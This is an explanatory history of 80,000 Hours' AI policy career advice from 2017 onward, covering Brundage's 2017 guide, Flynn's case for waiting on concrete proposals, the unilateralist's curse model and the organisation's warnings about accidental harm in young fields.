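# 80,000 Hours career guidance on AI policy and its revisions, 2017–2023

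## 80,000 Hours and the problem its AI policy advice addressed

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that advises people on which careers do the most good. Since 2017 it has urged suitable readers to work on AI policy, meaning society's decisions about artificial intelligence. At first it told them to research, learn and gain standing before promoting particular measures. In 2023 it rewrote the advice, listing advocacy among the useful kinds of work and slowing AI development as one possible aim. The readers it is proudest of include staff at leading AI safety organisations and the White House, so its career pages also show how a small, well-connected community thought about politics.

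Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, when both were about to graduate from Oxford and did not know what to do with their careers. They gave a lecture on their early ideas that February. Several people in the audience changed their career plans, and several asked them to set up an organisation. It hired a full-time team in 2012. The name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

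80,000 Hours reaches people through free articles, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice. By its own count, its website had reached over 10 million readers and its advisers had spoken to more than 7,500 people by early 2026. It writes mainly for people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries who are free to choose their work, and it aims its list of high-impact careers at unusually ambitious, high-performing people. Charity law bars it from recommending that readers work for, or give to, a particular party or candidate.

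80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts the organisation's total receipts at about £45 million as of January 2026. Over £20 million came from its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. No other listed donor gave more than £2 million. The foundation was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and most of the career guidance uses that name. It also employs people who work on AI policy, and 80,000 Hours recommends it to readers as a place to do such work, with a note that it is the main funder.

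### Why effective altruists took up advanced AI

Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and then to act on what they find. They compare problems and favour large ones that few people work on and where extra effort would make progress. 80,000 Hours is part of this movement and has been one of the main contributors to its growth.

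Many effective altruists hold longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Longtermists argue that future people matter and that there could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now. On this view, a catastrophe that ended humanity or locked it into a bad state would do far more harm than the immediate loss of life.

Longtermism and a preference for neglected problems both favor working on advanced AI well before it seems likely to do harm. To a longtermist, even a modest chance of catastrophe matters a great deal, and the case for working on a problem is stronger when fewer people already do. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In 2017 it published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage estimated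 that less than a tenth of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later. He also conceded a drawback of focusing on future problems, which is that people who work on existing ones can be more confident that the problem is real and that their work will do some good.

80,000 Hours wrote in *Working in US AI policy* that governments put less into long-term, speculative problems because they have a mandate to deal with pressing ones. In 2016 the White House published a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage recommended as a summary of the best thinking on near-term questions. But he told readers to be wary of its claim that the right policy today is the same whatever time horizon one considers. If that were true, there would be little need for a separate group of people to think about the long term.

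He was most concerned about a race between AI developers. If two companies or countries are both building powerful AI, and making a system safe takes time or reduces its performance, whichever developer skimps on safety pulls ahead. Each knows this about the other, so each has a reason to skimp first, though both would prefer that neither did. Brundage described this incentive in the first episode of the podcast, Wiblin's *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (2017). Engineers cannot remove it on their own, because even if they find out how to make an AI system safe, a developer afraid of losing its lead may not use what they found.

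### The terms

Brundage defined AI policy as “the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI”. He chose “societal” over “governmental” because companies and other bodies make many of the decisions, and 80,000 Hours later clarified that the term covered norms, best practice and private contracts as well as law. AI strategy is research into the large questions behind policy, such as whether control of AI should be widely distributed or concentrated. Brundage divided AI policy issues into short-term ones, such as liability for driverless cars, and long-term ones, which either arise only with AI far more advanced than today's or become much larger with it. He admitted that this distinction was not very solid.

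AI governance is the later and broader name for the field. *AI governance*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's main discussion site, defines it as the study of norms, policies and institutions that can help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI. People also use the term for the work itself, and apply it to both public policy and the internal rules of AI companies (which the older guides call "labs").

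In careers advice, career capital means the skills, knowledge, contacts, credentials and savings that help a person do useful work later. A career review is an 80,000 Hours article that assesses one line of work and explains how to enter it. Priority paths are the few careers the organisation recommends most highly, and long-term AI policy became one of them.

### Acting early or preparing

Someone who accepts all this still has to decide whether to press for measures now or prepare first. Brundage opened his guide with three reasons for acting soon: solutions could take a long time to put in place, some questions are easier to settle while AI is less advanced and fewer opinions and interests are entrenched, and nobody could rule out a sudden advance.

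Nobody knew which policies to press for. Brundage suggested to Wiblin that one way to deal with the race would be to make developers accept safety monitoring in order to get the latest breakthroughs or computing power, but he called this an illustration, not a worked-out proposal. Of the field as a whole he said “we don't yet have anything super actionable”. A badly chosen message could also do damage, because persuading a government that AI confers a strategic advantage may help start the race that the advocate fears. While opinion is unsettled and hardly anyone is paying attention, a handful of people can set the terms of the debate, including badly chosen ones.

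Waiting also has a drawback, since a policy career takes years to build. A reader who began a two-year master's degree in autumn 2017 and then spent four years in junior posts would have been ready in late 2023. Whether that was soon enough depended on when AI would become dangerous and when politicians would start to care, and in 2017 nobody could predict either. Political attention can be brief. In a recent career review, *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours warns that policy opportunities can open and close quickly, and it counts already being inside government when one opens as an advantage of the job.

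Preparation is therefore a gamble on timing that sometimes succeeds. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The center's researchers began working on AI export controls and related subjects in 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI, and they were ready to testify to Congress once the government wanted expertise. The case is good evidence that early preparation can work, but it gives little indication of how often, because it is a single success chosen afterwards by an organisation that had recommended the path.

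Advising thousands of people to learn first can be sound for each of them but a poor plan for the group. A new graduate loses little by learning first, because few officials would act on her proposals anyway. But if most of the people who worry about advanced AI spend the same years learning, people with other concerns will write the first rules.

### The documents and their dates

80,000 Hours edits its articles in place, so a page's original publication date is a poor guide to when its current wording was written. This makes it harder to trace how the organisation weighed these downsides.

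The 2017 guide has been lightly revised since publication. The podcast page of 6 June 2017 describes it as recently launched, which dates it closely enough. Today's copy opens with a notice that the content is likely to be outdated, but its reading list includes a post from 2022, and it refers US citizens to an article published in 2019. Other passages are plainly original, including one in which Brundage remarks that OpenAI, founded in 2015, “didn't exist two years ago”. Wiblin's interview with Brundage is a useful check on the guide because it records what Brundage thought at the time.

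The risk of error is much greater with the US article. Niel Bowerman, who became 80,000 Hours' specialist on AI policy careers, published it in January 2019 as *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. Its successor, *Working in US AI policy*, still carries the note “originally published in 2019”, but its text is from the July 2023 revision, so a reader who quotes it as 2019 advice will be quoting text written four years later. This has already happened in an online bibliography, which lists Bowerman's article under 2019 and summarises it with the hedge that the career is “in some ways” a high-risk one. Those words do not appear in the summary that 80,000 Hours posted on the EA Forum just after completing the article.

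That forum post is the best evidence for the early wording. It preserves the opening, the summary and the list of headings, but not the body. One small difference that matters is that the post says the jobs in which readers gain their expertise “may one day” lead to the most important AI policy work, while the 2023 text omits “one day”. A short extract on Giving Compass, a site for donors, preserves a little of the body, including a sentence that names only DeepMind and OpenAI as leading labs. The 2023 text adds Anthropic.

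The short career review of 2021 is better documented, because the forum copy of Todd's *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021) has the full text. Its exact date is less certain. 80,000 Hours' topic archive lists a career review under October 2021. The forum copy is dated 9 November, but a line in it about hiring begins "As of December 2021", so someone evidently changed the text after posting it.

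Cody Fenwick's longer review followed in June 2023 under the name "AI governance and coordination". 80,000 Hours later renamed it "AI governance and policy" and updated it in August 2024. Before that update, a condensed version appeared on the forum as 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, and an audio reading of the whole article, Fenwick's *AI governance and policy* (2024), was released on 28 March 2024. *The US AI policy landscape* followed in November 2025, and the older US article now directs readers to it. The two newest career reviews, on government work and on research, are undated. Both refer to the November 2025 article, and the midterm elections are still upcoming in the government review, which places them between November 2025 and November 2026.

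| Date | Document | Author | Evidence for the early wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 6 June 2017 | *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* | Miles Brundage | Podcast interview of the same month; today's copy has later additions |
| January 2019 | *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* | Niel Bowerman | Forum summary; short extract on Giving Compass |
| October or November 2021 | *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* | Benjamin Todd | Full text on the forum, with at least one later edit |
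| June 2023 | Career review of AI governance and coordination | Cody Fenwick | Condensed forum version; audio reading of March 2024 |
| July 2023 | *Working in US AI policy*, the revised US article | Niel Bowerman | Today's copy, apart from a later pointer to newer work |
| August 2024 | Update of the 2023 career review, as “AI governance and policy” | Cody Fenwick | Comparison with the audio reading shows what changed |
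| November 2025 | *The US AI policy landscape* | 80,000 Hours | Forum copy |
| 2026, undated | *AI policy in the US government* and *AI policy and strategy research* | 80,000 Hours | Current pages |

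## The 2017 guide put research before advocacy

Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington and moved to AI because he thought it more neglected. When Wiblin interviewed him in June 2017, he had recently joined the Future of Humanity Institute and was still finishing a PhD. Seventeen people commented on drafts of his guide, including Todd and Bowerman, who later wrote 80,000 Hours' own guidance on the subject. The commenters did not necessarily agree with all of it, but the field was so small that their involvement makes the guide a reasonable record of what insiders thought.

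### Short-term and long-term policy

Brundage classed biased algorithms, automated surveillance and modest job losses as short-term issues because societies already faced them. His long-term issues were accidents with superintelligent systems and the instability that such systems might cause between states. He thought this order could be wrong in two ways. Experts might be overestimating how long advanced AI would take, which would bring the long-term issues sooner, and the worst job losses might come after the safety problems.

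He expected long-term policy work to do much more good than short-term work because the stakes were higher, fewer people were doing it, and its concepts were less developed. He thought most decisions about the narrow AI systems of the day would not have very long-lasting effects in themselves. He saw short-term jobs mainly as a way to learn policy work and earn credibility, although some of the same policy tools might later apply to more powerful systems.

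Brundage gave no count of people, papers or money to support his estimate that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems, so it is best read as an insider's guess. In his 2017 profile of AI as a problem, Wiblin estimated that worldwide spending on making advanced AI safe was $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015, and that fewer than 100 people worked on it directly. Those totals include technical research, so long-term policy accounted for only part of them. Even if the true share of AI policy work on highly capable future systems was three times Brundage's estimate, most of the work was on other topics.

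His view that near-term decisions seldom last is easier to dispute. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, recommended the guide to an effective altruism conference in Boston that year. But in the same talk he said that long-term issues often look like near-term ones magnified a hundredfold, and that the near term was often the best place to act on them. *On the long term importance of current AI policy*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown, presents a stronger version of the argument, that later rules depend on the ones governments adopt now because those serve as precedents. If that is right, a reader who takes a job on driverless cars for the experience is already making some long-term policy, and she should care a good deal about what the rules say.

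Brundage told Wiblin that in his own research he looked for problems that spanned both periods, such as computer security, where researchers were already automating attacks and defences. Brundage's distinction was more useful for choosing a job than for dividing up the subject, and it lasted. Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Now, Later, and Lasting*, still saw a growing divide between people who focused on short-term effects and those who focused on long-term ones, and thought both kinds of effect critically important.

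### Why the answers were urgent

Brundage urged haste because solutions take time, views and interests harden, and AI could advance suddenly. His second appendix discusses how open AI developers should be with their papers and source code, which is a good example of a question better settled early. Openness speeds up science and makes it less likely that one group holds all the power, but it also helps malicious users and can encourage a race. Brundage wanted principles soon so that people could commit to openness where it did good without implicitly promising to publish dangerous work later.

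Wiblin's profile gives the evidence that 80,000 Hours found persuasive at the time for the chance of a sudden advance. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first beat a professional in October 2015 and five months later beat one of the world's best players four games to one. Some experts had expected this to take at least another decade. Wiblin also cited a survey of the 100 most-cited computer scientists. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw over a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2024. The survey is weak evidence for any particular date, but Brundage's argument depends only on a real chance that advanced AI will come early.

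Many of the questions he wanted answered were practical. Could developers agree in advance on what counts as a risky deployment of an AI system, and on when one would be legitimate? Which of their agreements would be enforceable? Would limits on autonomous weapons push development underground, or towards less responsible parties? Anyone drafting a treaty or a law would need at least provisional answers, and in 2017 very few people were looking for them.

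### Four roles, and the case against advocacy for now

Brundage divided the work into research, jobs in government or industry, advocacy, and recruitment. Researchers analyse the problem and devise or evaluate solutions. Officials and company staff consult the people affected, negotiate what is feasible and put it into effect. Advocates draw attention to the problem and to people arguing for good solutions. Recruiters explain the options to newcomers and introduce them to employers. Brundage listed employers for the first two kinds of work, but for advocacy and recruitment he referred readers to an 80,000 Hours profile on promoting effective altruism.

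Brundage ranked advocacy below research for the time being because of “the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote”. Earlier that year a conference at Asilomar in California had produced a set of principles for AI, one of which was to avoid arms races, but he said in the interview that it was unclear what any individual could do to stop one. Nick Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn had written a paper on what a good policy for superintelligent machines should achieve, and he thought they would readily admit that the field was still at the stage of high-level principles. He wanted a mechanism that developers would have an interest in joining, since he saw little use in asking companies or countries to do something totally against their interests.

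He did have one proposal ready, that governments hire people who understood AI and could deal with a crisis. An advocate could have pressed for that in 2017. But he did not want to rush governments into taking the lead on the longer-term issues, because they might speed up the race if they came to treat AI as a national security issue.

He did not object to advocacy as such. He suggested internships at advocacy groups as a way to learn how policy works, and his list of employers in short-term policy included the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had a definite demand. He wrote that advocacy might become critical over time if the preferred solution turned out to need many stakeholders. This condition fits with his remark to Wiblin that talent and computing power were concentrated in a fairly small number of organisations, so one could imagine them agreeing among themselves to be cautious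 in the later stages of development. Such an agreement might not need a public campaign, but a law or treaty almost certainly would.

The history of technical AI safety, which Brundage held up as the model for AI policy, fits his ranking less well, because publicity came before solutions and helped fund the search for them. By his account, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, together with Stuart Russell's talks and newspaper articles, brought the subject attention and legitimacy. A conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter that thousands of people signed and to research grants funded by Elon Musk. Detailed research agendas came afterwards.

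Brundage's definition of advocacy covers both this sort of publicity and pressing for particular measures. A shortage of proposals is a reason to delay only the latter. Someone who wants a government to fund research on AI risk does not need to know what the research will find. Arguing against publicity as well requires believing that attention itself can do damage.

### How good intentions could do harm

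Brundage did believe this, and gave two examples. An advocate could encourage an arms race by promoting AI as a strategic advantage and saying too little about cooperation. Someone could also discredit the field with poor analysis, or by presenting the problem in a sensational way that serious people dismiss. Brundage recommended caution and detailed discussion with experts. Wiblin's profile gives the same two warnings in nearly the same words, so the organisation shared his position.

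The mechanism in the arms-race example is plausible, since an official who hears that AI could be both dangerous and decisive in war may remember mainly that it could be decisive, whatever the speaker says about cooperation. But Brundage gave no example of this happening and no estimate of how likely it was. Flynn made a fuller case for waiting that September, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017).

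It is also hard to say where sensationalism begins. A copy of Wiblin's profile on the website American Security Today opens with a quotation from the science editor of the *Financial Times*, who wrote that “Human civilisation is at stake”. Many readers would call that sensational, but someone who accepts the profile's estimate of a 1–10% risk of serious catastrophe within a century could defend it as accurate. Researchers are also at least as likely as campaigners to produce poor analysis. A newcomer who took the warning seriously had some reason to hesitate before publishing anything.

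Brundage was more relaxed about this in conversation than in the guide. When Wiblin asked how seriously to take such concerns, Brundage called them reasonable and agreed that alarmists could discredit themselves and their cause. But he said there would be pictures of the Terminator whatever anyone did, and that people would dismiss AI safety anyway. Not acting was also risky, he added, because people who could contribute would fail to help. He recommended a middle course of building confidence gradually and staying modest about unfamiliar subjects.

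### The route into the field

A reader who followed the guide would start by studying. Brundage advised gaining some familiarity with many disciplines and deep expertise in at least one, and he suggested undergraduates consider combining computer science with political science, public policy or economics. Political scientists could draw on the history of nuclear arms races, and lawyers would know which legal tools might influence how companies develop AI. He thought the field was short of specialists in security and intelligence, and he was particularly keen for AI researchers to move into policy, since so few had done it.

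The 2017 guide advised everyone to keep up with the technology. Its rule of thumb was to read about three AI papers a week, with the aim of being able to talk shop with AI researchers at a conference, though not necessarily to write a paper. It added that finding the whole reading list boring was probably a bad sign.

Contacts mattered more than they would in an older field because much of the analysis was unpublished, and some existed only in documents that researchers shared among themselves. Brundage therefore told readers to go to conferences, talk to people in the field and look for internships at places doing the work. This was practical advice, but it left newcomers dependent on a small circle of insiders to learn what researchers knew and which proposals they considered good.

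Brundage recommended fellowships as a way to try working in government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs one that places scientifically trained people in Congress and the executive branch, and he had heard that it was a good way to learn how the political system works. It would not necessarily put fellows in the right place to solve AI policy problems within months. British readers could work for a member of parliament or join the civil service's graduate scheme. Those interested in research could start at universities or at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. He saw jobs in local government and small companies mainly as training, except in places like California, whose rules others might copy.

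The final aim was to reach a senior position in a government or a major AI company, because more senior people would be better placed to determine policy as AI matured. At DeepMind and OpenAI, though, Brundage was confident in recommending only safety, policy and similar jobs. Nobody could yet tell which positions would matter. At the time of the interview, the White House did not even have a nominee to direct its science and technology office. Wiblin worried that someone might rise steadily and end up on a congressional committee with no say over AI. Brundage replied that people in politics have to be opportunistic and should move if their committee loses relevance.

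He told readers without clear credentials in long-term AI issues that it might make sense to spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience. He thought it would “likely be years” before implementing long-term policy, rather than researching it, became especially critical, and by then they would know more about which organisations mattered. He still advised applying for key roles as soon as they opened, because the pool of talent was so small that people could be promoted very quickly.

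### Beckstead's test

Some readers could try the research straight away. Nick Beckstead, who researched and funded work on AI at Open Philanthropy, answered questions in the guide's first appendix. He thought it reasonable for smart, very interested and very self-directed people to spend 50 to 500 hours on a question in AI strategy to find out whether they could make progress. He also thought the field was undeveloped enough that a person working alone could plausibly add something.

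He named three problems he wanted someone to solve soon. One was how to deploy broadly capable AI systems safely. Another was to describe the most plausible ways transformative AI might arrive, and what companies, governments and researchers could realistically do in each. The third was to set milestones for measuring progress towards such systems, with a probability of reaching each one in 5, 10 and 15 years. A good result would be a paper that gave a clear overview of one of these topics or explained part of it especially well. He told people working independently to talk to as many serious thinkers on the subject as they could.

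The test took much less time than a PhD, but its results are easy to misread. A beginner who gets nowhere after 200 hours may lack the talent, or may have picked a question on which nobody could have made progress in 2017. The test also gives little evidence of fitness for government. Beckstead thought skill in office politics was likely to be very important for practitioners and less essential for researchers, and a few months of working alone on a research question will not show whether someone has it.

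### Urgent research and patient action

Brundage wrote that the world needed answers urgently, but that many readers could spend years preparing before they acted on any. These claims are compatible because an answer can be found early and used later. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had made the general argument in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. People see distant threats poorly, so those who work on a specific one may pick the wrong threat or the wrong remedy. Ord found it quite plausible that such work was worth less than a tenth as much now as it would be later. An early start is better for work that corrects a movement's direction, improves its members' abilities or brings in more people. Some research also has to proceed in stages, and adding staff at the end cannot make up for a late start.

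This is close to Brundage's order, since research on strategy helps set a direction and career capital improves people's abilities. But Ord counted political influence and advocates for the cause among the flexible resources worth building early, so his argument supports delaying campaigns for particular rules but gives little reason to delay winning allies. His case for waiting also weakens if roughly human-level AI arrives much sooner than he assumed. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of such AI was 2040, or 2050 for the leading AI researchers among them.

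Brundage's own reasons for urgency are harder to reconcile with his patience. If a solution takes ten years to implement, finding it early helps only if someone also starts implementing it early. The hardening of views and interests is a greater difficulty, because a good paper on openness does not stop companies and governments from settling on another policy while its author is still a junior researcher. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and it is often too late to change them once they are apparent. The paper suggests studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead, which can be foreseen while there is still time to change them.

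Brundage could not rule out a sudden advance in AI and did not claim to know when AI would reach any particular level, so he could consistently tell people to prepare for both fast and slow progress. But a reader who spent several years in training was betting on slow progress, because if AI advanced quickly, she would still be in a junior post and the research would be unfinished.

The plan therefore works if researchers find good proposals before the rules are settled and people then promote them. Brundage did not explain how anyone would recognise when to switch from research to promotion. He set no standard for a good proposal and gave trainees no way to tell when to stop preparing.

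In April 2024 Brundage called his "old career advice doc", presumably this guide, "basically obsolete" because the field had changed so much. In *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, Brundage (2024) gave more thought to timing. Policy research can come too early, when it is too abstract for any decision-maker to use, or too late, when the opportunity has passed. He noted that people inside companies and governments find it easier to see such an opportunity coming.

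## Why early policy proposals were thought dangerous

In September 2017 Carrick Flynn argued for waiting in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, at greater length than Brundage had. Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme. He posted the essay on the EA Forum in a personal capacity, not as 80,000 Hours guidance, but he referred readers to the 2017 guide for advice on how to prepare. Twelve people, including Brundage and Dafoe, commented on drafts. Flynn told readers not to take their help as endorsement, and said he would not be surprised if his own views changed.

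### Questions nobody knew how to ask

Flynn thought the field's most important questions were still too vague to answer, such as whether power over advanced AI will end up with one actor or several, how open research should be, and what starts an arms race or would slow one down. These questions overlapped, and most lay well outside the methods of any existing discipline. He called the work of sorting them out disentanglement research, meaning research in an area whose core concepts, questions and methods are still under-defined. He coined the term for the post and it caught on. The EA Forum wiki entry *Disentanglement research* credits him with it.

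Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave as an example the question of which scenarios for AI development are plausible and how the right policy differs between them. AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or it might jump from roughly its 2017 level to surpassing people at nearly everything. With a good list of scenarios, researchers could say that a policy would help in A and B but not in C. Garfinkel noted that Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, who had each written about how AI might develop, had found it hard even to explain their views to one another.

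Flynn thought very few people could do disentanglement work, and he had tried and failed himself. He compared the ability to an aptitude for mathematics or languages. He could recognise good disentanglement once someone had finished it, but the only way he knew to predict who would succeed was to look for people who already had, with Nick Bostrom as his model.

The rest of Flynn's plan depended on these few people. Once they had turned the vague questions into clear ones, researchers with more ordinary training in law, economics or international relations could answer them. Concrete recommendations would follow, which large numbers of people could then carry out. Until then, he wrote, implementing AI policy was mostly stalled.

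Flynn reported a “wide consensus in the community” that, apart from a few robust recommendations, nobody should act or propose concrete policy prematurely. He was probably right about what his colleagues thought. He cited no survey, but his job put him in touch with many of them, and a commenter who argued against the consensus accepted that it existed.

The undecided questions he listed were ordinary ones, such as whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI lab, and whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, even when they have not been careless. In an endnote he added that he had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that antitrust law and drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. He found this very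 counter-intuitive and concluded that rules of thumb from other areas of politics might not apply.

Flynn argued that mistakes in this area are hard to correct, so people who were uncertain could not simply try something and fix it later. Flynn gave two examples: it is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it. The arms race is the better example, because no government can end one just by changing its own mind. Legislatures do amend and repeal laws, and a bad liability rule may set one country back a few years. The argument is therefore strong against proposals that might alarm a rival state, but much weaker against, say, a reporting requirement that expires after three years.

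### Exceptions and preparation

Flynn allowed three exceptions. Governments could fund safety research, commit themselves to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively suggested a fourth exception for joint research projects between governments, based in relatively neutral countries and open to any member that accepted the common-good principle. One reviewer thought even this short list might be controversial.

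Brundage's comment on the fourth suggestion, which Flynn printed, illustrates the difficulty. He agreed that arms races are probably bad, but said there were many ways to avoid one and nobody knew which was best. A big new international project might leak information and politicise the subject. Subsidising developers that accepted inspection, an idea close to the one he had put to Wiblin, would also have drawbacks, he thought. Of Flynn's exceptions, only funding for safety research was close to something a legislator could vote on, while the others were aims that still needed a policy.

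Flynn expected that most people who wanted to help, including extremely talented ones, would find it difficult to contribute directly in the near term. He told them to build career capital and get into positions of influence, above all in the US federal government. He also suggested careers in lobbying, electoral politics and public relations, and wanted people to learn how to campaign before there were policies to campaign for. He asked people with a record of disentanglement research, or with expertise in Chinese politics, forecasting or a few other subjects, to get in touch at once. He asked the same of capable managers and administrators, since his own institute would need to fill four such posts within months.

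He thought all of them should stay close to the effective altruism community because they might have to move fast. There could be "a very narrow window of time" for a massive mobilisation, depending on how long the research took and how quickly AI advanced.

### The unilateralist's curse

Flynn's reasons would apply to someone deciding alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) formally sets out a further reason for restraint when many people can each take the same step without the others' consent.

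"The Unilateralist's Curse" uses the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people were in a position to introduce them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Because one person who thought it harmless could introduce them alone, it made no difference how many other landowners would have thought it a bad idea.

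Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and so overpay. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that the losing bidders may include everyone else in the world who has any interest in the item.

In the model, each person estimates the value of an initiative, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Everyone wants only the common good, and acts if her own estimate is positive. Suppose the initiative is in fact harmful, and that each person has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one. She then holds back with probability 1 − p. If there are N people and their errors are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is

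1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people could each propose a harmful AI policy to a government, and each had a 10% chance of misjudging it as good, the chance that at least one would propose it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance would be 10% with one person, 41% with five, and 88% with twenty. This holds even if nobody is reckless and the group's average judgement is excellent, because the person with the most favourable view of the policy determines whether it is proposed. In a larger group, that person's view tends to be more extreme.

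The chance that anyone acts can be much lower if the ten people's judgements are correlated. If all ten rely on the same memo and it is misleading 10% of the time, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance that anyone acts falls back to 10%. Partial overlap gives a figure between 10% and 65%. People in such a small field, who shared much of their analysis privately, probably did not make independent errors, so 65% is best treated as an upper limit for a group of that size and accuracy.

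Consulting one another helps most when people have judged independently. If the ten go ahead only when at least two of them favour the proposal, the risk falls from 65% to 26%, and if they require three it falls to 7%. But if they have all read the same misleading memo, the risk stays at 10% however many have to agree. For the same reason, the consensus that Flynn reported is weaker evidence if it came from people who comment on each other's drafts than if it came from strangers.

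Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. The obvious first step is to share data and arguments, but people can still disagree after full discussion, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information.

A person can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone, by asking what the initiative would be worth if her estimate were the highest in the group. In one version of the model, initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, and estimation errors are as large as the real differences between initiatives. If only one person is able to act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. With two people the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it rises to 1, so a sufficiently good proposal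 still passes. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects the common belief that the curse affects any group of agents, even those who allow for their own fallibility.

### Where the model fits policy badly

The curse also works in reverse, which matters for a community that tells its members to wait. If any one person can block an initiative, good ones will fail too often. Suppose the ten people are considering a beneficial proposal, each has a 10% chance of thinking it harmful, and all of them drop it if anyone objects. They will drop it 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat both cases as forms of the same problem, and under their principle, people shouldn't block initiatives alone either.

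One person's proposal is also probably not enough to cause the harm. One person can release rabbits or publish a secret, but passing a law takes a majority of a legislature, usually after officials and opponents have had a chance to find the mistakes. The model therefore fits a badly drafted liability bill poorly. It fits the harm Brundage worried about, convincing a government that AI confers a strategic advantage, much better, because one persuasive adviser might do it and nobody could take the idea back.

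The model also assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. Dalton and Vollmer gave a reason to doubt this for AI in a talk on accidental harm. The first person to speak publicly about safe AI development may link the idea to her own reputation and influence how others discuss it. A careful person therefore has a good reason to speak if someone less capable would otherwise go first.

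The largest difficulty is that the principle removes the bias only if everyone in a position to act follows it. Readers of the EA Forum could agree to hold back, but arms manufacturers, technology companies and ambitious senators had made no such agreement, and most had never heard of the unilateralist's curse.

The historical evidence for the principle is also thin. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, hoping to undermine nuclear secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case but say it may be too soon to tell whether the decision was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their concession that the principle does not clearly do well on past cases. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how often people who act alone are mistaken.

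### Accidental harm in a young field

80,000 Hours added the curse to its general guidance a year after Flynn's post. On 16 October 2018 it published *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (Wiblin and Lempel, 2018), which lists six ways that well-meaning people set back their own cause. The current text dates from later, since it discusses the December 2022 fraud charges against Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But the original introduction is preserved in 80,000 Hours' announcement, *New article* (2018). It also mentions six ways, and it includes a warning that the first people to work on a neglected problem have a disproportionate influence on the field's reputation, on who joins it, and on early decisions that may be hard to escape.

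The table gives the six with an example of each from the current article. The cases in the last column are hypothetical.

| How the harm happens | Example in the article | Possible case in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperience or poor judgement | Publicity about a dangerous technology brings it to the attention of people who would misuse it | An adviser stresses AI's military value and officials start a crash programme |
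| Damage to a field's reputation | The collapse of FTX hurt the causes Bankman-Fried had supported | A sensational report makes officials ignore a better one |
| Diversion of resources | A persuasive founder attracts money and staff that better projects would have used | A campaign hires several of the few strategy researchers |
| Locking in a poor choice | Early publicity tied 80,000 Hours to one kind of career | Later laws copy a bad definition from the first one |
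| Crowding out | People do not start a local group because an inactive one already exists | A think tank announces work on AI treaties and never does it |
| Coordination problems | Newcomers take up colleagues' time, and trust is harder to maintain | Two groups with the same aim lobby for incompatible bills |

The article's best evidence for Flynn's point about early choices is 80,000 Hours' own early mistake. When the organisation was new, it promoted earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. It thought this was a good option but was not confident it was the best. The idea easily attracted publicity, and years later many people still took it for the main recommendation, even after several statements that most people should not earn to give. The mistake involved only press coverage, not a law or treaty.

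80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* currently names AI policy and strategy as perhaps the riskiest area the organisation recommends. People dispute whether the problem is legitimate, the field has no established reputation, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is getting groups with conflicting interests to coordinate. Global health is safer because it is a large field with an accepted purpose, and its workers can often measure their success.

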